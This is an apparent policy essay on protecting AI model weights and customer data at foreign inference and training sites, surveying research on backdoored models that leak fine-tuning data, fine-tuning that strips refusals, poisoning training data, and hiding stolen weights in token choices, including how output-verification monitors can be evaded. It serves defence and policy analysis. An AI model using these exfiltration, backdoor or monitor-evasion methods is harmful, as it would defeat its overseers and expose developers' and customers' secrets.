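Attacks that extract tuning data threaten the customer more than the developer. A developer trains its model on an enormous amount of text, much of it public, whereas a ministry tunes on a few thousand files that may all be secret. An attacker who recovers one of the ministry's examples might learn a defendant's name.

*Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tests an attack by a dishonest supplier. The supplier trains a model to repeat its training questions whenever it receives a secret instruction, then releases the model. A customer who doesn't know about the instruction tunes the model on private data. The supplier can then give the tuned model the instruction and collect the questions in the customer's data.

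The team tested the attack on four open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion weights. In the best practical case, it recovered 76.3% of 5,000 fine-tuning questions word for word, and 94.9% when the supplier knew how the questions began. None of the defences the team tried worked well without making the model worse. The attack relies on a common default in training software, which teaches the model to predict the customer's questions as well as the answers. A ministry could change that setting, and probably should.

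The supplier needs only to send questions to the tuned model, so an air gap helps the ministry by preventing a supplier in another country from reaching it. The air gap would not help if the ministry later put the tuned model behind a public website to answer citizens' questions.

Someone who obtains the weights can also learn about the tuning data without a hidden instruction. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that compares a model's original and tuned weights and searches public text for documents that would produce a similar change. A model trained on the selected documents sorted news stories with 80% accuracy, compared with 65% for one trained on random documents and 88% for one trained on the real data. Because the method finds similar public documents, it would show roughly what a ministry's files were about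 without reproducing them.

An adapter alone can also reveal information about its tuning data. *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights* (2024) describes a way to estimate how many images were used to tune an image generator, with an average error of less than one image. *LoRA-Leak* (2025) examines tests of whether a particular record was in a language model's tuning data. Weight decay, a common training technique that discourages large weights, did not significantly hinder these tests. Confirmation that a named person's file was in the tuning data could by itself be damaging for the justice ministry.

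Later training doesn't reliably remove what a model has learned. In *Sleeping Secrets*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained small models to memorise email addresses from the archive of Enron, a bankrupt energy company, and then trained them on unrelated text until they recalled fewer addresses. The attack prompted each model to guess addresses, kept the guesses to which the model assigned the highest probability, and fine-tuned the model on those. Recall of the target addresses rose by 6 to 21 percentage points, although the attacker never supplied a real address. In one test, recall rose from 42% to 63% in a model that had been trained on the addresses. The same adapters (small sets of weights added by the fine-tuning) produced no gain in a model that had never been trained on the addresses.

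The largest model in that experiment had about four billion weights. The attack was much weaker on random strings and after unlearning, a procedure meant to make a model forget chosen data. *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?* (2025) found that fine-tuning made smaller models more likely than larger ones to leak their tuning data. A ministry that tunes a small open-weight model to save money may therefore put its files at greater risk than if it tuned a larger one.

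Developers have secrets of this kind too. After the main round of training, they teach a model to follow instructions, reason and refuse harmful requests, using carefully chosen examples that can be a competitive advantage. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave OLMo 2, an open model with public training data, only the marker that opens a user's turn. The model often wrote questions and answers with nearly the same meaning as items in its training set. Comparing the texts by meaning revealed at least ten times as many matches as comparing them letter by letter. Training another model on the extracted examples recovered a meaningful part of the original's performance.

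Barbero and colleagues say the attack doesn't immediately apply to closed models, because ordinary users can't control that marker. The operator of a server in a foreign ministry might be able to control it if the software that adds it runs outside the protected machine. Distillation would then be more damaging, since some of the answers would closely resemble the developer's own training examples.

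### How fine-tuning weakens refusals

Fine-tuning can also remove a model's safeguards. *TamperBench* (2026), a set of tests for this problem, notes that a few harmful examples can suppress a model's refusals, and that even harmless tuning can weaken them. A developer that offers fine-tuning as an online service can screen customers' data, though some customers have found ways to disguise harmful examples. Someone who holds the weights can fine-tune the model without this screening.

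Researchers have tried to build models that resist malicious fine-tuning, with limited success. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports a test in which an ordinary model gave harmful answers only about 1% of the time after mild tuning with an adapter, but 67.5% of the time after stronger tuning. The paper's own defence reduced the higher figure only to 61%, and another defence did worse than no defence. The paper's defence did better in some other tests, but not well enough to stop an intelligence service that could keep trying.

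Accidental damage may be the more immediate problem for a ministry. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) starts from the finding that models tuned for a particular field often refuse far fewer harmful requests. After tuning a model on its case summaries, the justice ministry would need to retest the model's refusals, because the original developer's safety results would no longer apply. The paper proposes copying the part of the original weights associated with refusal back into the tuned model, without further training.

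That repair needs both the original and the tuned weights. A ministry could do it on an open-weight model, but with a closed model it would normally need the developer's help. The developer would then have to bring the original weights to the ministry or take away a tuned model that might contain traces of the case files.

*Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (2026) reports that an adapter's weights can reveal what kind of objective it was trained for. An inspector could therefore check an adapter for signs of deliberate tampering. This would help a developer only if the ministry let someone inspect every adapter, and a host state that meant to misuse the model could hide one.

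A developer should therefore treat refusals as a default setting that the holder of the weights can change. Refusals stop ordinary officials from misusing the model, but a state with competent engineers can remove them. A useful risk review before sending a closed model abroad would test what the model can do after someone has tuned its refusals away. If that version would be too dangerous in the host state's hands, a promise to keep the safeguards on doesn't make the deployment safe.

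## Are inference-only sites safer than training sites?

A site that lets customers tune a model holds more secrets than one that only answers queries, so a developer might want to ban all training abroad. People in Washington and the industry have argued for a similar policy of training models in the United States and sending only finished ones to other countries. This would protect a developer's research well but do much less to protect the weights, which a site needs to answer queries.

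### Who would train at home and serve abroad

In 2025 the Trump administration described the planned Abu Dhabi campus as a cluster for inference, according to the newsletter In & Out AI. The newsletter's writer thought nobody would build five gigawatts just to serve the Middle East, and guessed that officials had no good way to justify training the best American models on a cluster the UAE owned. OpenAI has taken a similar position, making it a principle to keep the most advanced infrastructure in America.

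The idea has not yet been tested at the campus. OpenAI still hadn't signed a lease there in September 2026, according to unnamed people quoted in Hindustan Times' *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*. OpenAI did not comment. If the report is right, the queries OpenAI processes in the UAE probably run in another company's building.

The research firm SemiAnalysis supported the Gulf deals for a different reason. In *AI Arrives in the Middle East*, it argued that Gulf money and electricity would give American companies more computing capacity both at home and abroad. Its support was conditional on Washington enforcing tight security protocols.

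The best argument for treating the two kinds of site differently comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. He wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that data centres in less democratic countries can run frontier AI at large scale, but that this "does not confer the ability to push the frontier". He therefore ranked these countries as a much smaller danger than China.

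Amodei does not endorse the plan, though. He warned in the same essay that such governments "could in principle expropriate the datacenters", and urged caution about very large sites where the rule of law is weak. In a leaked 2025 memo, he called selling AI to the Middle East a "pure positive as long as we don't build data centers there", according to Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI*. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he imagined a world in which companies sell cures for diseases to authoritarian countries, but not chips or data centres. He also said it would be great to build data centres in Africa, as long as China didn't own them.

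So Amodei cares most about which government controls the territory and how many chips are there. He has commercial interests on both sides of the question. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, which has the Abu Dhabi project, but MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund, co-led a $30 billion investment in Anthropic in February 2026.

### What a training site adds to the prize

A host state that copies the weights gets the same finished model from an inference site as from a training site. The sites differ in what else is on the premises.

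| Item | Inference-only site | Training site |
|---|---|---|
| Finished weights | Yes | Yes, including models not yet released |
| Checkpoints (snapshots of the weights saved during training) | No, unless the site helps with later training | Yes |
| Training code and data | No | Yes |
| Research staff | Few or none | Many |
| Customers' prompts and logs | Yes | Only if it also serves customers |

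Training code, data and staff matter because a stolen model becomes outdated, perhaps within months, as its developer builds better ones. A thief who has the code as well as the weights, and has recruited two or three engineers, can build the next model himself. Checkpoints are also useful to him because a series of them shows how the model changed during training, and an early one may not yet have been trained to refuse harmful requests.

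A host state could also sabotage a training site. It might add corrupted text to the training data and so plant a hidden flaw in a model that the developer then sells worldwide. Tampering with an inference site would harm only that site's users. This is a strong argument for training models in the developer's home country, even if the host never steals anything.

For the justice ministry in the earlier example, however, an inference site is riskier than a training site, because it handles all of the ministry's case files, while a training site that serves no customers has none of them. Banning training abroad therefore does nothing to protect the ministry's prompts and logs, although it does prevent fine-tuning from leaving another copy of its files in an adapter.

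Amodei's premise that running a model doesn't help a country advance the frontier also weakens as models improve. He writes elsewhere in the essay that each generation of AI can help design and train the next. A government that seized a model capable of good AI research, along with enough chips to run thousands of copies, could use them to do some of the work of the expert staff that an inference site is supposed to lack.

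### How long it takes to copy a model through the network

Inference sites have one clear technical advantage. Researchers at a training site need to run new code every day and move large files. A server that only answers queries can run the same approved software for months and only has to send out text, so the developer can tightly restrict outbound data.

Suppose a closed model is as large as Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, its weights take up 2.8 terabytes. A thief with full use of an ordinary link of 1 gigabit per second (125 megabytes per second) could copy them in 6.2 hours. If the hardware let out only the site's answers, at a million tokens per second and four bytes per token, the limit would be 4 megabytes per second. Copying the weights would then take 8.1 days even if the thief replaced every answer with raw data, and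 users would notice long before the copy finished.

The larger files at a training site give little protection against theft. Training software commonly stores each weight as a 32-bit (4-byte) number, along with two 4-byte running averages used to calculate its next update. At 12 bytes per parameter, a full checkpoint of the same model is 33.6 terabytes and would take 3.1 days to send over the 1-gigabit link. But a thief could drop the running averages, which are useful only for continuing the same training run, and shrink the weights to one byte each before sending them. That would bring the transfer back down to 2.8 terabytes and 6.2 hours.

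### Checking that the answers come from the model

A clever thief would hide the weights inside normal-looking answers. A model writes by scoring every possible next token and picking one partly at random. When two words score almost equally well, a thief who controls the server could choose "big" to send a 0 or "large" to send a 1.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to detect weight exfiltration. A starting number, called a seed, determines all the random choices the server makes when picking tokens. Anyone with the weights, the prompt and the seed can therefore work out which token the server should have sent. A separate, trusted server repeats the calculation and flags answers that differ. Checking an answer is typically three to ten times faster than generating it token by token, because the checker can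 process the finished answer in one pass.

On an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters, this reduced how much data a thief could hide to less than 0.5% of the maximum, with a false-alarm rate below 1%. Rinberg and colleagues calculate that stealing a one-terabyte model from a site that sends out about a terabyte a day would take more than 200 days instead of one. The table's figures for the larger model use the same 200-fold reduction.

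| Way out of the site | Speed | Time to copy 2.8 TB | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-gigabit link | 125 MB a second | 6.2 hours | The thief has the whole link |
| Answers only | 4 MB a second | 8.1 days | Every answer carries raw data |
| Answers with checks | 20 KB a second | 4.4 years | The 200-fold reduction also holds for a model about 90 times larger |
| Cap from RAND's SL3 measure | 400 KB an hour | 800 years | The thief uses the whole allowance |
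| Carrying out a disk | Not applicable | Minutes | The thief can enter the building and get the key |

RAND's cap would allow about 28 tokens a second, enough for a few researchers but not for a ministry. A site that serves many people needs a higher cap, which makes the checks more important.

The checks are hard to run because chips round numbers slightly differently, so an honest server sometimes sends a token that the checker didn't expect. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, found at least one such mismatch in 41% to 87% of honest answers, depending on the model. They turned the 2025 rule into an alarm that sounded at the first token the rule rated dangerous. On all four models they tested, it went off on every honest run of 250 answers in the main comparison and missed every run by a thief who didn't know the seed. The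 2025 paper had not specified how to combine evidence over time, so this result shows only that one way of using the rule failed. Keri Warr of Anthropic worked on both papers.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues replaced the alarm with a running score that starts at 1 and changes after each answer. If 10% of honest answers contain a suspicious mismatch, then at the strongest setting an answer with a mismatch multiplies the score by 5.5, and an answer without one halves it. On honest traffic the average multiplier is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the score does not tend to climb. An alarm sounds when the score reaches 200. If later traffic resembles the honest traffic used to set up the monitor, the chance of any false alarm stays below 1% however long it runs. In the tests, the monitor detected thieves who lacked the seed after a median of 6 to 14 answers and raised no false alarms.

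A thief who knows the seed can do better, because he can limit his changes to near-ties, where honest servers also make mistakes. On one model, he sent 0.03 bits per token through 250 answers without setting off the alarm. A site producing a million tokens a second generates 250 answers in well under a second, so monitoring for longer might have caught him. Even if he were never caught, he would need about 23 years to send 2.8 terabytes at that rate.

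An attacker could send a 256-bit encryption key in about 8,400 tokens, or some 6,300 words of answers. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't stop the theft of small secrets. This limitation matters at a foreign site because someone who already has the encrypted disks needs only the key to read them.

### Why these limits don't bind a host state

A limit on outgoing traffic can't stop the host state from physically removing a disk. Any of the 15-terabyte disks in Google's connected server could hold five copies of this model. Only encryption would protect the weights on a removed disk, and the attacks on attestation described earlier show that the key may not be safe.

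Output checks are designed to stop an attacker who has taken over the inference server but has to smuggle data out through its answers. At an air-gapped ministry, the people reading the answers and the people running the server may work for the same government, in which case they have no need to smuggle data out.

The checks also conflict with the reason for having a local site. The checking server needs the prompt, so the ministry would have to let the developer's trusted machine read its case files. If that machine were abroad, the files would leave the country. If it were in the ministry's own building, the host state would control the checker too, and the site would hold a second copy of the weights. A developer could reduce the exposure by checking only a small random sample, but a justice ministry might not accept even that.

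Both defences still help against a foreign hacker or dishonest technician without the state's backing. Such people are probably many of those who would try to steal a model from a site like OpenAI's in the UAE. Slowing a thief down also helps more with an older model, since one that takes four years to steal will have little value by the time he finishes.

### The draft SL5 standard makes no exception for inference

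The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, the most detailed public plan for protecting model weights from top state attackers, treats inference as no safer than training. It is a preliminary draft from a non-profit task force that includes security engineers from frontier developers. The task force assumes attackers with about 1,000 experts and up to $1 billion to spend on a single operation over several years.

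Under the draft, any system that handles the weights of a developer's most sensitive models must sit inside a weight enclave, an isolated network within a larger one that has no outside connection. This applies to training, inference, fine-tuning and research into how the model works internally. Only approved, signed code may run in the enclave. Hardware limits how much data can leave, because an intruder could change a limit set in software.

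Each enclave has to fit in one building, and developers may not join two enclaves by network. To move weights between them, staff would carry encrypted disks, much as OpenAI reportedly delivered o3 to Los Alamos. This rule affects training more than inference, because copies of a finished model can answer queries in different buildings without communicating, while training one model across several buildings requires exchanging huge amounts of data. The task force admits that the rule may make such training infeasible and lists this as an open question.

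The draft assumes that the weights are much larger than the data that has to leave the enclave. Inference sites meet this condition more easily than most sites. The task force suggests shrinking the outputs further, for example by removing the model's reasoning text before an answer leaves the enclave, which would also make the outputs less useful for distillation.

A foreign ministry's server would also fail the draft's requirements for other reasons. The developer's security chief or site manager must certify the building. Only people who have passed the developer's strictest vetting may enter without an escort, and they must work in pairs. The task force doubts that private vetting is enough and thinks a developer may need a government's help, which in Abu Dhabi would come from the UAE's government.

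The draft is not binding, and developers decide which of their models it covers. Its main purpose is to protect models that do AI research inside the developer's own company. A developer could keep those models in enclaves at home and send less capable ones abroad under weaker rules. Security would then depend on how dangerous it would be to lose each model, which makes more sense than basing it on whether a site does training.

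### One site or twenty

Training at home and serving abroad also creates more copies of the weights to protect. A developer that trains its best model at one site and sells local inference to twenty governments has to guard the weights at twenty more sites.

If each of the twenty sites has a 2% chance of theft in a given year, independent of the others, the chance of at least one theft that year is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. The training site at home would still exist under the proposal, and its own 2% chance raises the total to about 35%.

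The 2% is an invented figure, but it illustrates how much safer inference sites have to be. For twenty of them to carry the same total risk as one training site, each would need a yearly risk of about 0.1%. If each inference site's risk were also 2%, a theft from the training site would have to do about 17 times as much damage as one from an inference site for the totals to match. That is a lot to assume, though not absurd if the thief also gets the code, data and staff.

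The sites' risks probably aren't independent either. If all twenty run the same software, one flaw could expose them all, and the total risk might be closer to that of a single site. On the other hand, the twenty host governments won't be equally trustworthy. If one of them has a 20% chance of taking the weights, the total risk is at least 20% however well the other nineteen behave, because one stolen copy is enough.

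Spreading sites out does limit the damage from bombing. Amazon has been unable to restore service in Bahrain after the Iranian attacks and says it has exhausted every way of recovering customers' data there, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026). A developer that serves queries from several countries can redirect them when one site goes down. Losing a training site could delay the developer's next model by months unless it had stored checkpoints elsewhere, and each of those would be another copy to guard. The UAE's idea of scattering its campus across the country would also create more copies to guard if every building needs its own copy of the weights.

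### When an inference site starts to train

A promise to use a site only for inference may not last. Much of modern training is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model's weights to favour the high-scoring ones. Generating the attempts is ordinary inference, so a developer short of chips could do that at a site in Abu Dhabi and adjust the weights in Texas.

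The site would still look like an inference site, but the developer would have to send it new weights every time it adjusted the model. The host state would then have access to unreleased versions instead of a model several months old. The draft SL5 standard includes a related idea, labeled speculative, in which sites do reinforcement learning separately and exchange their updates once a day on physical disks.

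Demand for chips also gives companies a reason to train models at inference sites. Another episode of Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, *Dylan Patel*, discussed how developers may move computing from inference to training as AI systems come closer to improving themselves. A company that had signed for thousands of chips in the Gulf would be under pressure to use them for its highest priority that year.

Hardware could make a promise to run only inference harder to break. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) studied how one country could check that another's data centre was not running a large training job. Among other measures, they suggest dividing the chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections can carry text answers, but not the updates that groups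 must exchange to train a large model together.

A limit of 4 megabytes a second on data leaving each group would slow a thief and also prevent several groups from jointly training the 2.8-trillion-parameter model. Each group would have to send out an update for every weight after each training step. At one byte per weight, one exchange would take 8.1 days, and training takes thousands of steps. Scher and Thiergart thought the limit would need only small changes to existing equipment, plus inspectors with access to the building.

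They also warned that methods for training across slow connections are improving. A limit of this kind would not stop fine-tuning either. The adapter for gpt-oss-20b described in the last section takes up about 120 megabytes, which would pass through a 4-megabyte-per-second connection in 30 seconds. The chips inside one group could also tune a model on the ministry's files without sending anything out. An operator could therefore truthfully claim that its hardware rules out large-scale training even if its customers tuned models every week.

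### What a host state gains by seizing the chips

A government could also take over the whole site. Unlike a thief with only a copy of the weights, it would then have enough chips to run the model, provided it could decrypt the weights.

Seizing a small site would provide little training capacity. The eight H200 chips in a server like Google's would need about 400 years to reach the old Diffusion Rule's training threshold, while 100,000 of them could reach it in 12 days. This is consistent with Amodei's view that foreign data centres pose little risk unless they are very large. It also means that whoever seizes a large inference site could use it for training, since the operator's promise to run only inference would no longer apply.

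The chips are valuable in themselves. Hindustan Times puts the cost of AI data centres at $50 billion or more per gigawatt, mostly for chips, so the 200-megawatt first phase in Abu Dhabi would be worth at least $10 billion. But G42 is building that site and may already own much of the hardware, so a seizure would mainly free the company from restrictions on its use.

The UAE would lose a lot by seizing American machines. In July 2026 Washington allowed G42 and its subsidiary Core42 to buy advanced American chips without a licence until 6 April 2027, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026). BIS can end this arrangement sooner. The November chip rule seems to have kept an exception for approved companies. Almost all of the UAE's supply comes from NVIDIA. A government that seized American machines would probably get no more of them, and the ones it had would become outdated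 within a few years. It also couldn't hide the seizure, though it might be able to hide a copied disk.

This deterrent is weakest when the host state already expects to be cut off. If Washington let the April 2027 arrangement lapse during a dispute, the UAE would have less to lose by taking what was on its soil. A developer should therefore monitor its foreign sites most closely when relations between the two governments are worsening, though that may also be when sending its own staff to check is hardest.

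Chips could also carry their own restrictions. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor attached to each AI chip that could limit which other chips the AI chip works with. The processor would sit inside a case that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. In 2024 they thought engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years and then add it to existing chips. They also suggested developing chips that can only run models. Such hardware would reduce what a host state gains by seizing a site, but the state would still have a working inference site.

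### When each kind of site is safer

An inference-only site is the safer choice abroad when the developer mainly fears hackers, dishonest employees, sabotage or the loss of its research. This holds only if the developer runs the site or at least keeps the keys elsewhere, limits and checks what leaves it, and refuses requests for tuning or reinforcement learning there. The developer should also send a model whose loss it could tolerate, and keep the number of sites low enough that the total risk doesn't climb as it did in the twenty-site example.

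A single site that both trains and serves models can be safer than many small inference sites if it is in a country with reliable courts and the developer controls the building. Guards, shielded rooms and vetted staff are affordable at one large site but not in twenty ministry basements. Such a site in Canada, serving several friendly governments remotely, would probably protect the weights better than an air-gapped rack in each of their capitals. Those governments would have to send their files across a border, and some would refuse.

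If the developer fears the host government, banning training on site protects its code, staff and future models, but not the weights of the model deployed there. A small site limits what the government could do with seized chips, and an older model limits what it could do with the weights. If the developer finds the remaining risk too high, it can serve the country from elsewhere, which may cost less than it seems. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), in a paper urging democracies to pool their computing, power and capital, found that computer equipment makes up most of the cost of an AI data centre and sells for similar prices worldwide, so cheap land and labour in a riskier country save a developer relatively little.
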